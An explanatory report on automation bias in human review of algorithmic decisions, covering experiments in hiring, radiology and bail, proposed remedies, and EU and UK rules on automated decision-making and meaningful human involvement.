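Accepting a recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean rereading the file, working out the right answer and writing down a reason. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. Some, chosen at random, had to correct any error they flagged, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

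A reviewer may also put in less effort because the algorithm is good. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out a model in which this is a reasonable choice. A recruiter can accept the AI's answer or study the application herself. Studying it always gives the right answer, but costs her an effort *C*, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. If the AI's output leaves her with confidence *p* that its answer is right, accepting is worth p to her and studying is worth 1 − C. She therefore studies the application only if

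p < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.2. If an AI leaves the recruiter 75% sure, she studies the application and always gets it right. If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, she accepts its answer and is right 85% of the time. The better AI therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 85%. The recruiter is still better off, because 0.85 is more than the 0.80 she gets from studying the application, after subtracting C. An employer who cares only about correct decisions is worse off.

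The result depends on how accurate the recruiter is when she studies an application carefully. If she were right only 80% of the time, the employer would want her to accept the better AI's answers without looking. Dell'Acqua assumed that careful study made her perfectly accurate, to keep the mathematics simple. He expects that in a more realistic version, accuracy would still fall at first as the AI improved, and then rise above its starting level.

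To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answer for everyone, including those the recruiters turned down. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate theirs was. Recruiters first judged four applications on their own and eight with the AI, learning whether each decision was correct. The next 32 decisions, made without feedback, counted towards the results and a bonus of up to $20.

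Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI judged applicants more accurately than those with the 85% accurate AI. They spent longer on each application, put in more effort and were less likely to select the applicant the AI recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for the difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but their habit of thinking for themselves lowered their accuracy when the algorithm was perfect.

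Inattention alone can't make a reviewer less accurate than the algorithm. A recruiter who accepted everything the better AI recommended would have been right about 85% of the time. Any recruiter who had that AI and did worse must have overridden it and introduced more errors than they corrected. An employer whose recruiters do this would do better to restrict overrides than to buy a less accurate system.

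Inattention lowers accuracy only when the reviewer's overrides would have fixed more errors than they introduced, and otherwise it can even help. Suppose the recruiter in the table reads only half the files and approves the software's other recommendations unread. She corrects 40 of its mistakes instead of 80, but spoils only 60 correct outputs instead of 120, so accuracy rises from 76% to 78%.

Reviewers find it hardest to stay vigilant when errors are rare. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A recruiter whose software is right 95% of the time must examine 20 recommendations, on average, to find one mistake. Most of her checking will seem pointless, and she will have little chance to practise recognising errors.

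### Seeing the answer first

Even a reviewer who reads every file may read it differently once she knows what the algorithm recommends. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, a tendency for judgments to stay close to the first figure or answer a person sees. A recruiter who has seen "reject" may notice a gap in a CV before the work on either side of it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

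| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

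Anchoring is probably only part of the explanation. After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists had reason to trust the system, and some images may have been hard to rate without help. The table compares images that had correct suggestions with images that had incorrect ones, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

A trial that also tests reviewers without AI gives a better estimate of how much bad advice lowers their accuracy. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. An ordinary AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. In a smaller trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave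 44 doctors trained in using AI a language model's advice on six cases. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73% across all six, compared with 85% for those whose advice was error-free.

These trials show that wrong advice misleads trained people, but they can't separate anchoring from ordinary trust. Doing so requires comparing people who see the advice at the start with people who form their own view first. In Green and Chen's bail and loan experiments, making a prediction before seeing the advice raised the average score by only about 0.01, which suggests that anchoring was a small part of the problem there.

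People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a correct answer. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to overturn an initially correct estimate. That is far below the error rates in the mammography study, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to deciding first.

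### Sharing the blame

A reviewer might also protect herself by following a recommendation she doubts. If things go wrong, she can point to the system, but if she had overridden it, the mistake would be hers alone.

Albright puts this into a model of a bail judge who cares about criticism. Requiring a cash deposit costs the judge something if it keeps the defendant in jail. Release without a deposit costs her more if the defendant then misses court or commits a crime, because everyone can see the mistake. She asks for money when

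chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct

Suppose a judge suffers a loss of 1 if a deposit keeps a defendant in jail, which happens half the time, and a loss of 5 if a defendant commits misconduct after she was lenient. Requiring a deposit has an expected loss of 0.5, so she requires one for any defendant with a risk of misconduct above 10%. If she is blamed less for misconduct when she followed a recommendation to be lenient, and her loss falls to 4, her threshold rises to 12.5%. She now releases defendants with a risk between 10% and 12.5% without a deposit, although her opinion of their risk hasn't changed.

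A change in Kentucky law made it possible to test this. From March 2011, court officers used a fixed points system to sort defendants into low, moderate and high risk, and could tell the judge the result by telephone. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without a deposit for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. If judges used the algorithm only for information, a recommendation based on risk levels they already knew should not have changed their decisions.

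Lenient decisions became about 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants. This increase overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To isolate the effect, Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff of 14 points, who received the recommendation, with those just above it, who did not. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely after it. After allowing for judges who had not previously used the risk levels, she estimates the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

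A second check covered people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without an algorithm that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright describes the results as consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame, but other explanations are possible. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have treated it as an instruction. Overriding it also took slightly more effort because a judge had to give a reason, though a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. The study doesn't measure whether the additional lenient decisions were mistakes. It shows that a recommendation can change decisions without changing what the reviewer knows about the case, and a wrong recommendation could do the same.

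The same incentive can make people harsher. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Judges facing re-election also became more likely to follow recommendations to detain, as the previous section described. A reviewer who acts from fear of blame may already know that an output is wrong, so getting better at spotting errors would not change her decision.

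### Following a biased recommendation

Effort, anchoring and blame could all lead a recruiter to accept an algorithm's discriminatory recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a European Commission study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

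About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and mildly favouring Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

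But the rate of agreement, whether high or low, doesn't show how much an AI influenced people's decisions. Although the professionals ignored much of the advice, their decisions still reflected part of its bias. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men. The discriminatory AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

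Whether recruiters erred by following the discriminatory hiring model depends on whether the standard is accuracy or fairness. By the researchers' own checks, the discriminatory model was about 91% accurate and the fair one about 85%, so a recruiter who followed the discriminatory one wasn't necessarily predicting badly, but she was letting gender and nationality influence her choice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

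Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger effects in résumé screening. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. The résumés were of comparable quality, and names and memberships indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preferences, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed the biased recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant.

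The difference from the Commission's study may come from how much information people had. When two candidates are about equally good, a recommendation can decide between them, and accepting it seems harmless because either choice is defensible. The discrimination appears only over many decisions, so a recruiter who reviews one file at a time may be unable to detect it, however attentive she is.

### Experiments that find little automation bias

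Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments and did not find it. Participants made a decision about teachers' employment with the help of a prediction that other evidence called into question. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert in the first two experiments, which had 605 and 904 participants, or in the third, which had 1,345 civil servants.

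This comparison is narrower than the trials with planted errors. It shows that people deferred no more to a bad algorithm than to a bad expert, but they may still have given too much weight to both. The result is therefore little reassurance for an institution adding software to a process that previously had no adviser.

In the second Dutch experiment, people also followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert.

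A comparison of cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the public suggests that training or selection affects automation bias. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets on a task that 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries had done in 2022. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the advice against a guide, so anyone who followed wrong advice had evidence against it.

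When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in practice rounds. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% of cases) than when it was still being tested (4.6%). The public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advice.

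It is unclear why the cadets differed from the public. They were better at the task, knew more about AI, had volunteered for the study and took the test three years later. Overall, they also changed their answers only a little over half as often as the public, so they may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to change their minds at all. General trust in AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the two groups had nearly identical trust scores and trust did not predict who followed wrong advice. In the annotation experiment, by contrast, attitudes to AI mattered most.

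The admissions experiment is the largest of the three and the only one in which experts made real decisions. A more favourable score is unlikely to have raised the chance of admission by more than about one percentage point. But the chance was only about 4% to begin with, so a relative increase of about a quarter remains possible, which is not far below the 30–40% increase that Albright found for bail recommendations. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. Since admission has no agreed right answer, the experiment measures the scores' influence on decisions rather than errors.

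### Where the effect is likely to be strong

The form of the output is one likely reason the results differ. Kentucky's judges already had a risk level, and their decisions changed when they also received a recommendation for how to act on it. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, without a recommended decision. A reviewer could therefore ignore a score of 6 without the visible disagreement that rejecting a recommendation involves.

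A second possible reason is that some reviewers have more independent evidence than others and can interpret it better. Admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, and long experience of judging them. Inexperienced radiologists had an image they could not interpret reliably, and they deferred most often. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who noticed many miscalculated scores, had the caller's account as well as the family's records. But more information doesn't guarantee vigilance. The students in the flight simulator let errors pass even though they had gauges that were always right, and participants in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

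Workload may also matter, because the monitoring studies found the most complacency among people with several things to do at once. In many experiments, participants can focus on a single task, so the results could understate the bias in a busy office. Other experiments include errors in a third or half of the cases, far more than a good system would make. Errors that common may make people suspicious, so these experiments could also understate how often reviewers miss rare ones.

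The admissions officers had one more protection against omission errors, because a person reviewed every application whatever its score. If an employer's recruiters open only the files that the software recommends, even the most careful recruiter will miss a good applicant with a low score, and because of the selective labels problem, the employer will never discover the mistake.

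## Attempts to make human review effective, and what the law requires

To raise accuracy, a remedy for poor review has to get reviewers to reverse more wrong outputs (a higher *h*) without reversing many more right ones (a higher *f*), or keep them away from cases where their review would lower accuracy. Few designs have done this. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone and people using the algorithm. People using the algorithm did best in only 16.

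### Explaining the output

Many systems give reasons for a score. If the recruiter's software shows that it deducted 15 points for a two-year gap in a CV, and she knows the applicant spent those years nursing a parent, she can see that the deduction was a mistake. Such explanations should help her tell wrong outputs from right ones.

Experiments have mostly found that explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't make people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, but no more accurate. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on predicting incomes, cited in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations can make the final decisions less accurate. In the experiments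 that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference on average. One likely reason is that a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. If the software has misread a ten-year career as one year, "too little experience" will look like a good reason for rejection to anyone who doesn't check the dates.

Daish and colleagues' own experiment, from November 2026, used explanations for a different purpose. In it, 48 Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. Beside each AI recommendation, they saw a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and which facts about the candidate contributed to the bias. The researchers adapted the cases from Florida criminal records so that the same criminal histories appeared equally often for men and women and for Black and white candidates. Half of the candidates in each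 group had reoffended.

Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI's recommendation and 32 with the recommendation and a chart.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap that chance alone would produce (points) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

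Accuracy stayed the same, as it should have, since neither the recommendations nor the charts contained any information about the candidate. The researchers had set the recommendations to be right exactly half the time and had drawn the charts from random numbers.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, because the gaps between groups shrank. But they measured the gap separately for each participant and ignored its direction, and a person who judges only four Black and four white candidates will usually show a large gap by chance. The last row of the table gives the average gap for someone who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race or sex. This gap falls almost exactly as the reported gaps do, because the number of decisions rises. The researchers write that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the unequal numbers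 of decisions, but the charts can account for little of the drop in their results.

They also report that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the charts. The 45% is surprisingly low, because half of the candidates reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time must be right in more than half of their denials taken together. The average across participants can be lower if some of them denied parole to only one or two people, so this improvement may also reflect the small number of decisions. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They found the system harder to use with the charts.

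### Judging before seeing the output

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think about a case before they can rely on the algorithm's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to make a meal healthier. One version showed the AI's suggestion only if participants asked for it. Another made them choose first and then let them revise, and the third made them wait before the suggestion appeared.

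Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these features than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They also disliked the features that most reduced this overreliance. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the features may be least effective for the reviewers who need them most.

Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Suppose the recruiter, whose software is 80% accurate, has to write down her own decision before she sees its recommendation. She then reverses 55% of its wrong recommendations instead of 40%, and 20% of its right ones instead of 15%. In 1,000 applications, she corrects 110 mistakes instead of 80 but reverses 160 correct recommendations instead of 120, so accuracy falls from 76% to 75%. In Green and Chen's experiments, predicting first improved accuracy slightly.

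### Training and feedback

People seem to learn more from experiencing an automated system's errors than from hearing about them. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), participants learned to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Some practised with an aid that occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis, while others only heard that it could. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In a follow-up to the flight simulation described earlier, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors if they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

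In both simulations, anyone who checked could find the right answer. A recruiter who rereads a CV will notice misread dates but may be no better at predicting how the applicant would perform. Training people to check therefore helps most with malfunctions, such as the miscalculated scores in Allegheny County.

Feedback has worked less well. Participants' predictions got worse when Green and Chen told them the outcome of every case. Recruiters also lack much of the feedback they would need, because they can't see how rejected applicants would have performed (the selective labels problem). An employer could partly make up for this by including a few applications that the software has plainly misread and telling recruiters afterwards which ones they missed. That would give them practice at spotting malfunctions, though not at predicting performance.

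Reviewers also need enough time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI marked badly or to concentrate on borderline marks. Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether this made the checking more accurate, but an institution can have its reviewers focus on similar cases.

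### Sending reviewers only some of the cases

The simplest way to divide the work is to let the software decide the cases where it is more accurate and a person decide the rest. The reviewer then doesn't have to recognise the software's errors. But this division assumes that people follow the software whenever it gives a recommendation, and they often don't.

McLaughlin and Spiess start from what people actually do with recommendations. In their model, a company designs software that sees an applicant's file, and a manager who knows other things, perhaps from an interview, makes the decision. The software can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or give no recommendation. A manager may respond in four ways:

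- *Ignore*: she makes the same decision whatever the software recommends.
- *Comply*: she does what it recommends.
- *Defy*: she does the opposite.
- *Change*: she departs from her own choice whenever there is a recommendation, whichever way it points.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can only move a manager towards the recommended action, which rules out the last two responses. To predict her decision, the company needs to know only what she would do without a recommendation and whether she would comply with one. The loss from her decisions has two parts:

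total loss = loss if every recommendation took effect + change in loss from her departures

Ordinary software minimises only the first part. The recommendation that minimises the total can be different, because a recommendation matters only if the manager would follow it for that applicant.

Suppose 100 applicants have files that look alike to the software. Of these, 45 would do the job well and 55 would do it badly, so ordinary software recommends rejecting them all. After interviews, the recruiter is sure about 50 of them. Whatever the software recommends, she correctly rejects 40 of those and correctly hires the other 10. She is unsure about the remaining 50, of whom 35 would do the job well, so she follows the software's recommendation. Without a recommendation, she guesses about those 50 and gets half of them right.

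| Recommendation for all 100 | Right if it took effect | Right after the recruiter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 55 | 65 |
| None | not applicable | 75 |
| Hire | 45 | 85 |

The recommendation to hire would be the worse one if it were applied automatically, but it leads to the best decisions when the recruiter decides. She has already recognised most of the weak applicants, so the ones she needs advice about are mostly good.

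McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea online. Each participant made 25 decisions about hypothetical applicants, and the researchers randomly varied which recommendation algorithm they saw. Each algorithm was designed around a different assumption about when people follow recommendations. The one designed for people who follow them only when uncertain produced the best results. Its users made better decisions than people without help and than the best algorithm alone, which few combinations of people and algorithms achieve.

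A company would find the design harder to use on real applicants. It would need to know when its managers are unsure, whether they follow the software's advice in those cases, and how the applicants would have performed. Because of selective labels, it mostly sees performance only for the applicants it hires. Managers' responses may also depend on how they think the software works. The recruiter could interpret "hire" correctly if she learned that it might mean "hire if you are unsure", but if she took it as a forecast, she might start hiring weak applicants she now rejects.

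A more modest version of this approach is to withhold some recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, which found that people relied more on advice when they received it only sometimes, and that choosing the right moments to give it improved their predictions. For X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues likewise calculated that it was better to divide the cases between the AI and radiologists.

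The evidence on accuracy therefore favours selective review over reviewing every decision. But if an employer lets software reject some applicants without review, those rejections may be *solely automated decisions*, which data protection law treats differently from decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

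A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person is involved at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in hiring as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 post by the software vendor Privacy Track.

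Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, public benefits and the courts. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

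These requirements do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment were warned about the discriminatory AI, but its bias still affected their choices. Article 14 requires conditions that make good oversight possible, but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

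### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

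Employers may now generally let software reject applicants, but they must tell applicants about the automation and let them contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. *When the computer says no*, a summary by the law firm Blake Morgan, lists these requirements among the safeguards. The older restrictions still apply if the decision relies even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

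Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires that the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it was appropriate is not meaningfully involved. Neither is a specialist who helped to set up the scoring, because that work ended long before anyone submitted an application.

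Selective review is therefore lawful for most UK employers, but they have to acknowledge that the unreviewed decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The ICO found that many did not realise this.

### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went on to the next stage. The regulator concluded that in practice many of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

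In its example, software grades job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she looks at the green candidates first, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. By the ICO's test, the red candidates received a solely automated decision even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates may have had a real review in the same process. Automation bias is one possible reason for what she does, but workload is enough to explain it.

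The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places. Spending five minutes on each application would take one person more than 830 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. Employers buy the software to avoid that work, so they have little reason to review the candidates it ranks lowest.

Employers who wrongly believed that a person was deciding thought the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them, so they hadn't put the required safeguards in place. Many did, however, have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. The ICO lets employers choose between involving a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate and treating the decisions as automated, with the required safeguards.

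The employers volunteered, and the ICO describes its work as neither an audit nor an investigation. Firms with something to hide were probably less likely to take part, so the problem may be worse elsewhere, but a self-selected group of this size can't show how common it is. The ICO also didn't study outcomes, so its findings don't show how many rejected candidates would have done the job well. Its test is whether a person really takes part in a decision, so a recruiter could meet it for every applicant and still make the software's decisions less accurate.

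The final guidance on automated decisions had not been published by late November 2026, when the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described it as forthcoming. The ICO (2026) had consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May, and an ICO timetable then gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. It must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take that code into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

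### The case against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks that laws of this kind rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Others emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, or demand that human involvement be meaningful.

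Green first objects that all of these approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, while most research suggests they can't do so reliably. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and when they mention research on how people use algorithms, it is usually to warn that people rely on them too much.

The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it can do harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. An agency that might otherwise have had to defend the algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who may have had little chance of noticing the error. The ICO's findings show a similar effect among private employers, where the presence of a hiring manager led employers to conclude that they didn't need the safeguards for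 automated decisions.

Green proposes that an agency should have to pass two stages before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. It would first publish a written justification showing that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, human oversight would not make it acceptable. Green opposes both banning algorithms altogether and letting them decide alone.

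The evidence supports Green's first objection for the average reviewer, but it is weaker support for a claim about what people can do. About one in ten of the bail judges beat their algorithm, and the Allegheny County workers noticed many miscalculated scores. This strengthens the case for testing oversight locally, since an agency can't learn from a general rule which kind of reviewers it has.

The randomised trial in Dane County shows that such tests are possible, but a small agency may have too few cases to learn much from one. Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof on agencies that want to use an algorithm. An agency that can't meet it will keep its existing procedure, often an official's unaided judgment, even though nobody has had to provide comparable evidence for that procedure. If the algorithm would have been more accurate, people will be harmed by mistakes it would have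 avoided.

### Reasons for review that accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several others, including giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. They argue that lawmakers who require a human should make clear what that human is for.

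One such purpose is accountability. A court or a superior can ask an official why she refused a claim, and can discipline her if she had no good reason. But this is fair only if she could have decided otherwise. Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, hold that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, has control over her own actions and is motivated to do the job properly. The manager who glances at red candidates has the power to intervene but has not learned enough to use it. Green objects to holding someone in her position responsible for the result.

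Another purpose of human review is to deal with circumstances that no rule foresaw. Green himself accepts that treating people as individuals requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context. This benefit can be missed if review is judged only by accuracy. Suppose reviewers in a benefits office lower accuracy from 95% to 94% over 10,000 claims, making 100 more errors overall, but save 20 families in unusual situations from losing their homes. The review may still be worthwhile if most of those errors are small and easy to correct. If the office can describe the unusual situations in advance, it could send only those claims to a person and avoid many of the additional errors.

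Sometimes an algorithm applies a rule correctly and the result is still unjust. If a reviewer then makes an exception, measured accuracy falls because decisions are scored against the rule. The Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants may have been doing something similar. An institution that wants such exceptions has to decide who may make them, or they will depend on which reviewer a person gets.

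The right to contest a decision is the easiest of these purposes to combine with accuracy. Nobody has to review every case, because people who think a decision is wrong can ask for a review. They can also give the reviewer private information, such as the reason for a gap in a CV. But people who could win may not ask, because they lack time or confidence or don't know that software made the decision. Most of the privacy notices that the ICO read were too vague to tell candidates properly how employers were using automation.

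## What job applicants say about human involvement

To inform its work on automated decisions, the ICO also commissioned research on what job seekers think of them. *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, by the research agency Revealing Reality, describes four online focus groups with 33 people in the UK who had applied for a job in the previous three months. One group was looking for entry-level work, one for graduate jobs and one for mid-level professional jobs. The fourth was mainly people who viewed automated decisions negatively. Half the participants came from groups that biased software or other barriers to hiring might put at a disadvantage.

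Each group met for about two hours. Participants talked about their recent applications before anyone mentioned automation. The researchers then described four levels of automation.

| Level | What the software does | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | Filters applications on basic requirements | Most were comfortable with it early in the process |
| Moderate | Narrows down the applicants, and a person makes the final decision | Most liked having a person in control but worried that keyword searches would miss good candidates |
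| Comprehensive | Assesses candidates and makes recommendations, with human oversight | Mostly negative, though some thought tests fairer than keywords |
| Full | Decides with no person involved | All reacted negatively |

Most participants doubted that employers used full automation, yet they accepted simple filters that can amount to it. They regarded such filtering as administration because it checks facts that are either right or wrong. But if software rejects everyone without a driving licence and nobody considers the rejections, they would probably count as solely automated decisions under the ICO's test.

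Most also assumed that people make better decisions than software. Their only explanation was that a person can use common sense and read between the lines. One entry-level applicant imagined a strong candidate who meets five of six criteria, and thought a recruiter would see the candidate's strength while a machine would reject them for missing one criterion. Recruiters do make such exceptions, but in the research on experts described earlier, exceptions barely improved the accuracy of predictions.

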